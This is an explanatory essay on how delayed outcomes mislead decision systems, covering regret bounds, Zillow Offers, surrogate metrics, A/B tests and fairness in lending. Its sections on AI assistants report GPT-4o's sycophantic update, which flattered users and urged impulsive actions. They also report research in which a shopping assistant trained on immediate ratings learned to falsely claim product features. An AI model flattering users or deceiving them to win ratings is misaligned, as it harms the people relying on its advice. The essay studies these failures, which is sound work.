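Online learning algorithms make a series of decisions and update as the results come in. An algorithm's *regret* here is its total shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) examines how delay affects regret in two settings. In the *stochastic* setting, outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In the *adversarial* setting, outcomes can follow any sequence, including the worst one for the algorithm.

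Let R′(n) be the limit on regret after n decisions without delay, and let G be the largest number of outcomes that the learner is waiting for at any one time. With delay, the limits become

stochastic: R′(n) + constant × G

adversarial: (G + 1) × R′(n/(G + 1))

Regret often grows with the square root of n. Setting the constants to 1 and G to 99 gives these limits:

| Decisions | No delay | Delay, stochastic | Delay, adversarial |
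|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | about 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 1,100 | 10,000 |

When outcomes are random, the 99 missing results resemble those the learner already has, so their absence matters less as the record grows. In the adversarial setting, the limit stays ten times as high no matter how long the learner continues.

Joulani and colleagues' method for the adversarial setting explains the multiplication. It runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, and each copy waits for the result of its last decision before making another. If 99 results are always outstanding, 100 copies take turns, so each learns from only one case in a hundred. When the learner eventually sees how every option would have turned out, no method can do better in the worst case, where the world changes each time the learner is about to catch up. Joulani and colleagues did not know whether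 this is also true when the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, as a lender does.

A lender is somewhere between the two. Borrowers are not trying to defeat its model, but the economy can change before the results arrive. If conditions last six months and outcomes take a year, the lender learns from those outcomes only after the conditions have ended.

When delays are random, the maximum backlog, G, depends mainly on the average delay, so a few very late results have little effect. If results take 100 decisions to arrive on average, the formula from Joulani and colleagues gives an expected maximum backlog of at most about 180 over 10,000 decisions. Delay here means the number of decisions made before a result arrives, not the number of months. A lender that makes 3,000 loans a year and waits two years for each result has 6,000 outcomes outstanding, and doubling its lending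 would double that backlog.

Later researchers looked for algorithms that do well in both settings without knowing which one they are in, and for algorithms that cope with extremely long delays. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites examples of both kinds of algorithm.

All these results assume that each outcome arrives labeled with the decision it belongs to. A lender can match a default to a particular loan and still not know what caused it. Between the application and the default, the lender may have replaced its model, raised its rates and cut the staff who help struggling borrowers, while unemployment rose. A longer delay allows more such changes, which makes it harder to assign credit or blame to any one of them.

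### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, encountered most of these problems with Zillow Offers, a business it ran from 2018 to 2021 that bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Each offer started from the Zestimate, Zillow's automated estimate of a home's current value. A pricing expert usually adjusted that figure, and other models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. This description comes from shareholders who sued the company, as summarised by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022).

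Zillow's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*) gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. Those figures are for estimates of current value. Zillow Offers had the harder task of predicting future prices. On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) said that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, and that it had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold. An error about the direction of the whole market can't cancel out across thousands of sales the way errors on individual homes can.

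In the second quarter of 2021, when house prices were rising at an unprecedented rate, Zillow earned a return of 5.76% of the sale price on the homes it sold. It had bought most of those homes months earlier. In the third quarter, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), so most of the new purchases had no result yet.

Accounting rules required Zillow to recognise some losses before it sold the homes, by comparing what it had paid for them with what it now expected to get. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced a write-down of $304 million for the third quarter and said it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. In the fourth quarter, it lost an average of $24,738 before interest on each home it sold, or 6.19% of revenue.

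Zillow overestimated prices when it bought the homes, then underestimated them when it wrote the homes down. According to its *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022), homes sold for more than it had expected in November, and write-downs for the two quarters came to $405 million, $160 million below the midpoint of its estimate.

In 2021, the segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot* calls this a write-down, but the annual report puts write-downs at $408 million. The segment had also lost $320 million in 2020, when it sold about a third as many homes as in 2021, so the business was losing money before its 2021 forecasts went wrong.

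### What went wrong at Zillow

Zillow says nobody could have forecast prices well enough. Its chief executive said the forecasts had been both too high and too low, by far more than the company had thought possible, and that it would be naive to assume this would not happen again. *MIT Sloan Management Review* puts more of the blame on the model, which it says failed to adjust when the market became more volatile in 2021.

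The shareholders allege that Zillow was missing its purchase targets and believed it was underestimating the rise in house prices, so managers added "overlays" to the prices that its algorithm and analysts had set. According to the 2022 order, they allege that the overlays averaged 4 to 8 percentage points between about June and August 2021. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), a later order from the same court, gives a maximum of 7% and adds that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors at the time that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand.

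If the shareholders are right, the overlays could account for a large part of the losses. Returns fell by about 12 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters. Paying 4 to 8 points more for each home would explain a third to two-thirds of that drop, if Zillow bought most of the homes it sold in the fourth quarter at the higher prices. Zillow would also have overshot, because it corrected for the strong spring market with offers whose results arrived in the autumn. A single swing is weak evidence of overshoot, though, because the market was also changing.

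The complaint also describes how Zillow may have lengthened its own feedback delay. To offset the higher purchase prices, it allegedly ordered less work from renovation contractors and paid them lower rates. Many contractors turned jobs down, and unrenovated homes piled up. Zillow blamed the backlog on shortages of labour and materials. Whatever the cause, homes took longer to sell, which exposed Zillow to the market for longer and postponed the evidence that it had paid too much.

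Darden's *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a business-school teaching case, suggests adverse selection as another possible cause. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. Suppose half of its offers were 7% too high and half 7% too low, and owners accepted 15% of the high offers and 5% of the low ones. The offers would be right on average and 10% of owners would accept, but Zillow would overpay by an average of 3.5% on the homes it bought. Adverse selection would reduce profits in good quarters as well as bad, so on its own it doesn't explain why returns fell so sharply.

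If the model failed to keep up with the market, Zillow's predictions got worse, but if managers overrode a reasonable model, the company's decisions got worse, and a more accurate algorithm might not have saved the business. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the algorithm's price, the final offer and the resale price for each home, but Zillow's published results give only totals and averages.

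The courts have not established how much of the loss was the algorithm's fault either. In 2022, the judge let most of the shareholders' case proceed, but at that stage he had to treat their allegations as true. Zillow denies fraud and says it disclosed the risks of a business that didn't work out (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Three weeks after the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million in cash (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The settlement still needs a court's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the court approves it, there will be no trial to resolve the question.

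## Using short-run measures to stand in for long-run results

A lender that has to wait two years to find out who defaults could judge a new policy sooner by looking at missed payments in the first six months. Statisticians call an early measure that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. Cancer trials often use tumour size in the same way, because survival takes too long to observe.

Large online platforms run thousands of experiments a year and rely on surrogates for most of them. The early results usually show correctly whether a change will help or harm the long-run outcome. When they are wrong, an organisation can adopt a harmful change because its early results looked good.

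### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

The standard test for a surrogate comes from a 1989 paper by the statistician R. L. Prentice. Once we know the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment must not help us predict the outcome any better. In the lender's case, borrowers with the same early payment record would have to default equally often whether or not they came under the new policy. This usually means that the policy affects defaults only through early payments, and that no hidden factor affects both early payments and defaults.

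A single measure rarely meets this standard. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise children's later earnings partly through skills that test scores don't capture. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measures into one number, the predicted value of the late outcome. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and from what was known beforehand.
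2. Run an experiment with the new policy, record the early measures, and use the model to predict each person's late outcome.
3. Compare the average prediction in the group that had the new policy with the average in the group that didn't.

Suppose a lender wants to know whether text-message reminders prevent defaults. In its old records, 4% of borrowers who made every payment in the first six months defaulted within two years, compared with 24% of those who missed a payment. It sends reminders to 5,000 new borrowers chosen at random and none to another 5,000. After six months, 15% of the borrowers with reminders have missed a payment, compared with 20% of the others. The predicted two-year default rate is 0.85 × 4% + 0.15 × 24% = 7% with reminders and 0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 24% = 8% without. The lender concludes, 18 months before the two-year results are in, that reminders prevent one default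 per 100 loans.

The estimate also looks more precise than one based on actual defaults would. If the old records are plentiful, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance is likely to move it) is about 0.15 percentage points for the predictions and 0.53 for actual defaults. The predictions vary less because they leave out everything that happens to borrowers after month six. The smaller standard error also doesn't account for the possibility that the method's assumptions are false.

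The method relies on three assumptions. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must satisfy Prentice's criterion. And the relation between the early measures and the late outcome must be the same in the old records as in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They proved that nobody can test these assumptions with only the data the method uses. The lender, for example, has old records that don't show what reminders do and an experiment that doesn't yet show who defaults.

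Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme with nine years of data on participants. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and estimated them from Riverside's first six quarters and the records of three other sites. The estimates came close to those from the actual long-term results, and for average employment the standard error was 35% smaller. This is encouraging, but all four sites ran the same programme in the same state, so comparability was easier to satisfy than it often is. The researchers suggest building a library of surrogates that have already worked for a given type of programme.

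Prentice's criterion can be less plausible in other settings. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which subscribers should get price discounts. The criterion would require the discounts to affect long-run retention only through early outcomes, such as how much content subscribers consumed and how much they paid. That assumption would fail if subscribers learned to expect a discount every year.

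### How a surrogate can get the sign wrong

Suppose the lender next tries a payment plan with low instalments for six months and higher ones afterwards. Only 10% of borrowers on the plan miss an early payment, instead of 20%, so the model predicts that defaults will fall from 8% to 6%. But many borrowers can't pay the higher instalments. Defaults reach 9% among borrowers with a clean early record and 29% among those who missed an early payment, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 29% = 11%. The plan reduces missed early payments but increases defaults, a result statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

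The payment plan fails Prentice's criterion because it affects defaults directly, through the later instalments. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) explain in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* that the paradox can also occur when a change works entirely through the surrogate. In that case, a hidden factor that affects both the surrogate and the late outcome causes the paradox.

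Suppose some of a streaming service's subscribers have more free time than others. They watch five more hours a week, and would be 15 percentage points more likely to renew if everyone watched the same amount. Suppose also that each hour of viewing lowers the chance of renewal by 1 point, perhaps because people run out of things to watch. In the service's records, the heavy viewers renew 15 − 5 = 10 points more often, so each extra hour seems to add 2 points. If a new autoplay feature gets everyone to watch one more hour, the service will predict a 2-point rise in renewals, but renewals will fall by 1 point. Bibaut and colleagues and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) both propose versions of the method that allow for hidden factors but require other assumptions.

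A surrogate can also stop working because the new treatment differs from the old ones. Athey and colleagues give the example of a shop that ran informative advertisements and learned that people who click tend to buy. If it then tries a clickbait advertisement, clicks will rise without increasing sales. Adding the time people spend on the shop's website as another surrogate should reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

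### How often short tests agree with longer ones

Online platforms have the most evidence on how often such errors happen. In an A/B test, a platform shows a changed version to one random group of users and the existing version to another. Most tests last two weeks or less, but the companies' goals are for the next quarter or year.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most did not think that effects often change sign between the short run and the long run. They suspected that published research exaggerates the problem because reversals make more interesting papers. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the outcome itself, such as first-week visits as a stand-in for visits over six months.

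Some published results support using short-run measures as stand-ins. Microsoft researchers looked for experiments in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, so the early result was far too high but had the right sign.

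The most detailed check comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days. The tests covered 1,098 groups of users who saw a changed recommendation algorithm. The early predictions and the two-month results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. None of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the early predictions turned out to be significantly harmful at two months.

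The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the two-month results showed no significant effect, and a method that never found an effect would have agreed with all of those. The 95% figure also looks slightly too high. The early predictions showed no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, so they must have differed from the two-month results in at least 7.5% of cases. Finally, the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so more than a fifth of the later outcome was already known.

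The results for launches are more useful. The early predictions picked out 65% of the changes that were significantly better at two months, and 79% of the changes they favoured were in that group. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix can accept missing the rest because it would need about 1.54 (1/0.65) times as many tests to get the same benefit, and cutting tests from two months to two weeks would let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the extra ideas are as good as the current ones.

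### Effects that reverse or keep growing

The workshop's experts said early results are less reliable for some kinds of change, including changes to content quality, some price changes, and games that push players hard to spend money. The effects of advertising changes tend to keep the same sign, but they can grow for a long time.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users | After one month, about 0.4% more posts seen | After two years, less activity overall |
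| YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style | After three weeks, 0.5% less watch time | After three months, more watch time than in the comparison group |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | At first, less time spent | After a year, more time spent |
| Pandora, a music service, varied the number of advertisements | Effects already visible at two months | After a year, effects that could be more than twice as large |

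The Facebook and YouTube ranking cases come from an earlier workshop paper, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. It relies on a leaked Facebook document and two books, and gives no figure for the size of either later change. In the Facebook case, the most important measures demoted clickbait and pages built to show advertisements. Clickbait gets more clicks today, but people it often disappoints may eventually visit less. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people at first worked harder at refining their searches, then gradually came back less often.

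In all these cases, an immediate effect combines with a slower one. Experts told Sigerson and colleagues that a change in social media ranking takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the remaining effect halves every month, only about 15% of the total has appeared after a week and 75% after two months.

When the slow effect has the opposite sign, even a test of two months can mislead. Suppose that removing a quality measure raises activity by 0.5% at once, and that users' growing disappointment eventually lowers it by 1%, with half of that loss appearing every six months of whatever remains. The net effect after t months is then 0.5% − 1% × (1 − 2^(−t/6)):

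| Length of test | Net effect on activity |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | +0.45% |
| Two months | +0.29% |
| Six months | 0 |
| Two years | −0.44% |

A company that compared its two-week results with its two-month results would find that they agreed, and would launch a change that lowers activity in the long run. The high agreement at Netflix therefore shows that two-week results usually predict two-month results, but it can't rule out slower reversals.

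### What the platforms' evidence leaves open

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that little systematic public evidence exists on how effects develop over time. Long tests are expensive, so companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes. Companies also tend to stop tests that begin very badly, so they know less about whether early harm predicts later harm than about whether early gains last. Short tests overrepresent people who use a service every day and miss anyone who didn't visit during the test.

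Prentice's criterion fits a one-time treatment, such as a training course, that affects long-run results through its early effects. A permanent change, such as a new ranking algorithm, keeps affecting users after the test ends, so early measures can't capture its whole effect.

A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-run result when people try to raise it directly. One workshop participant described a team whose past tests show that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise but will no longer be a good predictor of activity on day 60.

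Old records that don't come from an experiment are an even weaker guide. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, researchers compared the true effects of advertising with estimates from a range of statistical methods applied to ordinary usage data. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The experts therefore preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments when enough were available.

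Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict a new test's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days. They looked for past tests whose effects had followed a similar path and fitted a model to how those tests ended. Their method does not require Prentice's criterion to hold for individual users. It predicted effects more accurately than methods that extrapolate the outcomes themselves, although those were simplified versions of the surrogate index that used only daily averages. It needs a large stock of finished long tests, which few platforms have.

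Past tests can give a misleading picture of how well early results predict late ones. If one group happens to contain keener users, it will look better both early and late, so early and late results will move together even across tests of changes that did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each test's users at random into two halves and taking the early result from one half and the late result from the other, so that the same chance differences no longer affect both results.

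Sometimes the outcome arrives during the test but is too noisy to use on its own. Most changes at a subscription service affect retention so little that only a very large test can detect the effect. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) recommends combining the surrogate with the real outcome. The real outcome should get more weight in larger tests, and the surrogate should get more weight when it has tracked the real outcome more closely in past tests.

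All of this concerns how well a company can predict progress toward its own goals, but people may keep using a service that does them no good. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect users' satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to measure. The effects may be small, or the tests may be too short and too small to find them. There are signs that greater use doesn't always bring greater benefit. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the company allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

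### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Developers of AI assistants have a similar problem, because they can easily find out whether a user liked an answer but rarely learn whether the advice turned out well. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

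OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within a week of the release, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what happened in training and testing. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

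Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

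The two accounts imply different remedies. A longer test should help if feedback came too early, but the harm appeared quickly enough for OpenAI to notice it within two days of the full release. Its A/B test mainly recorded what users liked, and many people like being agreed with, so the same test might have given the same result after three months. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release, and that concerns about a model's behaviour can stop a release even when the A/B results are good.

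### Training on ratings given after the consequences

A developer can also ask for ratings later, once people know how the advice worked out. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people rate an answer before acting on it, the model can get a better rating by making them too optimistic about the outcome.

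In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping assistant. The shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses one of three products or buys nothing. Only the assistant can see the products' full details. The researchers scored the shopper's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

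Researchers trained small language models as shopping assistants, with a larger language model playing the shopper and rating them. In one version, the shopper rated the assistant straight after the conversation. In the other, it rated the assistant only after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training, but the shopper's real benefit fell below zero, so the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When ratings came after the outcome, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

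The researchers then had 200 people use the two kinds of assistant:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew whether the product was suitable (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants seemed about equally good on immediate ratings alone. For the assistant trained on those ratings, the researchers found no significant correlation between a person's immediate rating and how much they actually benefited.

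The experiment was a favourable case for hindsight. Nobody spent their own money, and buyers learned a single, easily checked fact within minutes. When the consequences of advice take years, a developer has to simulate them, which again means predicting a late outcome from early information. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation matter less than errors in people's expectations, because the assistant's answers can't influence the simulated outcome. That removes the incentive to mislead. But if the simulation wrongly shows that some kind of advice leads to good results, training will still favour that advice. The researchers also accept that their method would need to adapt to decisions with several stages.

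### Following chatbot users for longer

Some researchers have begun to measure how a chatbot's style affects people over several weeks. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

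Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. Their feeling of being understood also grew over that time. A developer who tracked these ratings would have had no reason to change anything. Yet these people were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent as much time with others as before, but they now felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew.

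The 0.19-point difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure rather than one of the study's main tests, but it is worth taking seriously because it runs in the opposite direction to the ratings after each session. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without being told which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, so giving users more choice may not solve the problem.

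Three weeks is also a short time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. It found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with others. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but they did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so lonely people may have turned to the characters because they were already seeing less of their friends.

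## How repeated decisions change the people they are about

Repayment raises a borrower's credit score and default lowers it, so the effects of lending decisions build up in borrowers' scores over time. A policy can look fair when a bank tests it and later lower the scores of the people the bank meant to help. A policy that looks costly on past data can also pay for itself because borrowers become better customers.

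Most of the research compares equality of opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants, with *demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates among all applicants.

### How one round of lending changes a group's scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, calculated how a single round of lending changes a group's mean credit score. For each possible score, they multiply

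share of the group with that score × chance of approval × average change in score if approved

and add up the results. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points, default takes away 150, and a refusal changes nothing. Someone with a chance p of repaying can therefore expect a change of 75p − 150(1 − p), or 225p − 150 points, which is zero when p is two thirds. Anyone with a lower chance does better, on average, if the bank refuses the loan.

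The bank has its own break-even point. If it earns €100 on a repaid loan and loses €400 on a default, it needs a repayment chance of at least 80%. On average, lending to a borrower with a 70% chance would raise the borrower's score by 7.5 points but lose the bank €50. Liu and colleagues proved that if the bank's break-even point is above the borrowers', as it is here, a bank that simply maximises profit never lowers a group's mean score. It refuses everyone a loan would hurt on average, and also some people a loan would help.

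Suppose group A has 1,000 applicants, 200 at each of five levels of risk, and the bank approves the safest first:

| Chance of repaying | Bank's average profit per loan | Average score change per borrower | Approval rate once the bank includes this level | Change in group A's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +€50 | +52.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 70% | −€50 | +7.5 | 40% | +12 |
| 50% | −€150 | −37.5 | 60% | +4.5 |
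| 30% | −€250 | −82.5 | 80% | −12 |
| 10% | −€350 | −127.5 | 100% | −37.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the relation between the last two columns the *outcome curve*. Here it peaks at an approval rate of 40% and crosses zero at about 65%, where the mean score does not change. A profit-maximising bank would choose a rate of 20%. The group's mean score would rise by more than that policy achieves at any rate between 20% and 44%. From 44% to about 65%, it would still rise, but by less than at 20%, and above that it would fall.

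### When a fairness rule lowers scores

Suppose group B has 7,000 applicants, of whom 80% have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest a 50% chance. The bank's most profitable policy is to approve 80% of B and 20% of A. Under demographic parity it has to approve the same share of both groups, and it will choose 80%. Raising that share from 60% to 80% costs it €50,000 in group A but earns it €70,000 in group B.

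| Policy | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B | Change in A's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% | 80% | +10.5 |
| Equality of opportunity | 60% | 77% | +4.5 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −12 |

Demographic parity eliminates the approval gap on the day of the test. But 320 of group A's 800 borrowers then default, and the group's mean score falls by 12 points.

The rule does harm here partly because group A is small. If B had 2,000 applicants instead of 7,000, the bank would give more weight to its losses in A and would set the common rate at 40%, the best rate for A's scores. Liu and colleagues proved that, in general, demographic parity lowers a group's scores if the group is a small enough share of applicants and lending to it at the other group's rate would lower its average score. They also found settings in which equality of opportunity does harm and demographic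 parity helps, so neither rule is always safer.

They then applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers, while equality of opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. When the bank lost ten times as much, neither rule lowered scores, because a bank that needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even lends cautiously even under a fairness rule.

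Fairness rules are more likely to help when a bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because it is then lending that group too little. Liu and colleagues suggest that if a bank could predict score changes well, it could skip these rules and choose the approval rate that raises the weaker group's scores most within a limit on lost profit. In the example, it would approve 40% of group A and give up €10,000 in profit.

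### How much depends on the assumed score changes

The gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are assumptions, and the conclusions depend on them. If repayment added 150 points, borrowers would break even at a 50% chance of repaying, and demographic parity would raise group A's mean score by 24 points instead of lowering it by 12. If repayment added only 25 points, borrowers would break even at 86%. A bank with a break-even point of 80% would then lend to some people whom the loan hurts on average, and the proof that profit-seeking does no harm would no longer apply.

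Refusal may also harm the applicant. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application can slightly lower a real credit score, and someone who can't borrow may miss a chance to earn more. If a refusal lowered the score by 50 points, a loan would be better than a refusal for anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying.

A group's mean score also does not show what happens to individuals. Under demographic parity in the example, 480 people in group A gain 75 points each and 320 lose 150 each. Many of the 480 would not have received a loan under the profit-maximising policy. The model leaves out the value of what they did with the money, and the harm to the other 320, whom debt collectors may pursue.

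### When the fairer policy also pays the lender

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use similar score changes to show how the opposite can happen. They compare policies that give different weights, from 0 to 1, to fairness and to the lender's own loss. On past data, more fairness never reduces the lender's loss. They then judge each policy on the population it produces, as in performative prediction.

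A first loan can be worth making because it may lead to a profitable second one, as with the newcomer who had no credit history. If an applicant is exactly at the lender's break-even point, the first loan costs the lender nothing on average, so the lender profits on average if repaying it makes the applicant any more likely to repay the next one. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing more.

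The same is true of applicants just below the cut-off, whom a profit-maximising lender refuses and a slightly fairer policy accepts. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that giving fairness little or no weight is then a mistake for both sides. Some fairer policy would, once deployed, leave the lender and the worse-off group at least as well off, and one of them better off. Their proof requires that:

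- lending to a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that person, on average, cheaper for the lender to deal with later than a refusal would;
- the lender pursues fairness by reducing refusals in the worse-off group, without refusing more people in the other group.

If the lender instead tries to close the gap between the groups, it may also turn away good customers from the advantaged group. Its gains from the disadvantaged group must then exceed its losses from the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

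Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the same US credit data with 500,000 simulated applicants. A default lowered an applicant's credit score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. The lender lost five times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. The policy with the lowest immediate loss had a cut-off of about 655 for Black applicants.

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights below this were a mistake for both sides | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
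|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. When the lender instead tried to close the gap, it raised that cut-off. Most applicants were white, so its losses among them outweighed its gains, and in that case it did best by ignoring fairness.

This result is compatible with the harm that Liu and colleagues found. If repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, borrowers with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying gain from a loan on average, and the lender can earn back its initial loss. A policy that reaches far below that range lowers scores. But the comparison includes only the lender's results in the later population, so it leaves out what the lender lost on the extra loans in the first round. That loss is tiny just below the lender's break-even point,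 but it may not be when the cut-off drops by 75 points or more. Fairness here also means fewer refusals, which doesn't guarantee higher scores.

### Accuracy that improves because borrowers get worse

Valdrighi and colleagues add a warning for lenders that judge themselves by accuracy. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 50% chance of repaying. If the lender refuses them all, their chances stay the same, and when it refuses them again the next year, its decision is wrong for 50 of them.

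Now suppose the lender lends to all 100 people and 50 default. Repaying leaves a borrower's chance of repaying another loan at 50%, but defaulting cuts it to 20%. In the second year the lender refuses the 50 defaulters and is wrong about only 10 of them. Whatever it decides about the other 50, it is wrong about 25. Its errors have fallen from 50 to 35, although nobody's prospects have improved and 50 people's have declined.

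The researchers simulated lending in which scores could only fall. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell and the lender's accuracy improved. The apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers measured the lender's profits and losses instead of accuracy.

### What happens over many rounds

Fairness in every round doesn't guarantee fairness overall. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) extended the lending model to many rounds, and *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) explains one of its findings. Suppose a lender approves 50% of creditworthy applicants in each group one year and 90% the next. If group A has 300 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 100 in the second, while group B has 100 and then 300, the lender approves 60% of A's and 80% of B's over the two years. The groups had equal approval rates each year,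 but most of A's creditworthy applicants applied in the stricter year.

Refusals can also change who applies. In *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), simulated people become less likely to apply for a loan as they see more refusals. Under equality of opportunity, 15% to 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the researchers had the lender narrow the wealth gap instead, nearly everyone got a loan at some point, and the lender kept two thirds of its maximum profit. But borrowers in this simulation lose nothing when they default, so a loan can't make anyone poorer. This favours a policy that lends to nearly everyone.

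Survey evidence suggests that some people give up on applying for credit. Ladeira (2023) estimates that about 44% of Americans who didn't apply because they expected a refusal would have got a credit card if they had applied. When such people stay away, a lender can look fairer. If 100 people from a group apply and the lender approves 40, its approval rate is 40%. If 50 of the 60 it refused never return and it approves the same 40 the next year, its rate rises to 80%, although it is lending to nobody new.

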